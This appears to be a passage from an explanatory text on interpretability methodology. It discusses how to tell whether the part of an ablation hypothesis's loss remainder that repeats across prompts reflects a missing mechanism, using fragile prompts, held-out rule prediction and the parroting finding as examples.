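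The split doesn't explain the overall average of 0.40 nats. If every prompt had exactly that remainder, the repeatable variance would be zero, even though the hypothesis might be missing something important. The method also needs replacements that vary. Zero ablation always inserts the same value, so all of its results repeat.

The donor-dependent part isn't necessarily noise either. For instance, donors that contain a rival name might do more damage than others. Sorting the results by donor features would reveal such a pattern.

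### Why a repeatable remainder may have no simple mechanism

A network with random weights gives the same output every time it receives the same prompt, so a hypothesis about that network could leave a remainder that differs between prompts and repeats perfectly, even though the network has no mechanism to find. The ten-bit circuit is similar, because its 1,024 outputs are fixed but no rule predicts them.

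Prompts can also differ consistently because some predictions are easier to change. If the intact network's two best answers are nearly tied, almost any disturbance can reverse their order. The remainder would then be larger on those prompts whichever set of donors is used, even if the hypothesis omitted nothing specific to them.

Researchers can look for structure by trying to predict the repeatable part of the remainder. They could use 200 of the prompts to find a short rule and test it on the other 200. For example, the remainder might be larger when the current token has appeared before. If the rule predicted 0.12 of the 0.16 in repeatable variance on the new prompts, three-quarters of that variance would be predictable. Researchers should first control for how close the network's two best answers were, so that they don't credit the rule with variance caused by fragile prompts.

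The rule would still only describe where the hypothesis fails. To show that the rule reflects a mechanism, researchers would have to find the components involved, add them to the hypothesis and check whether the remainder shrinks on new prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did much of this when they identified parroting.

If no rule works, the researchers may have been looking in the wrong units, as the earlier studies of modular multiplication apparently did.
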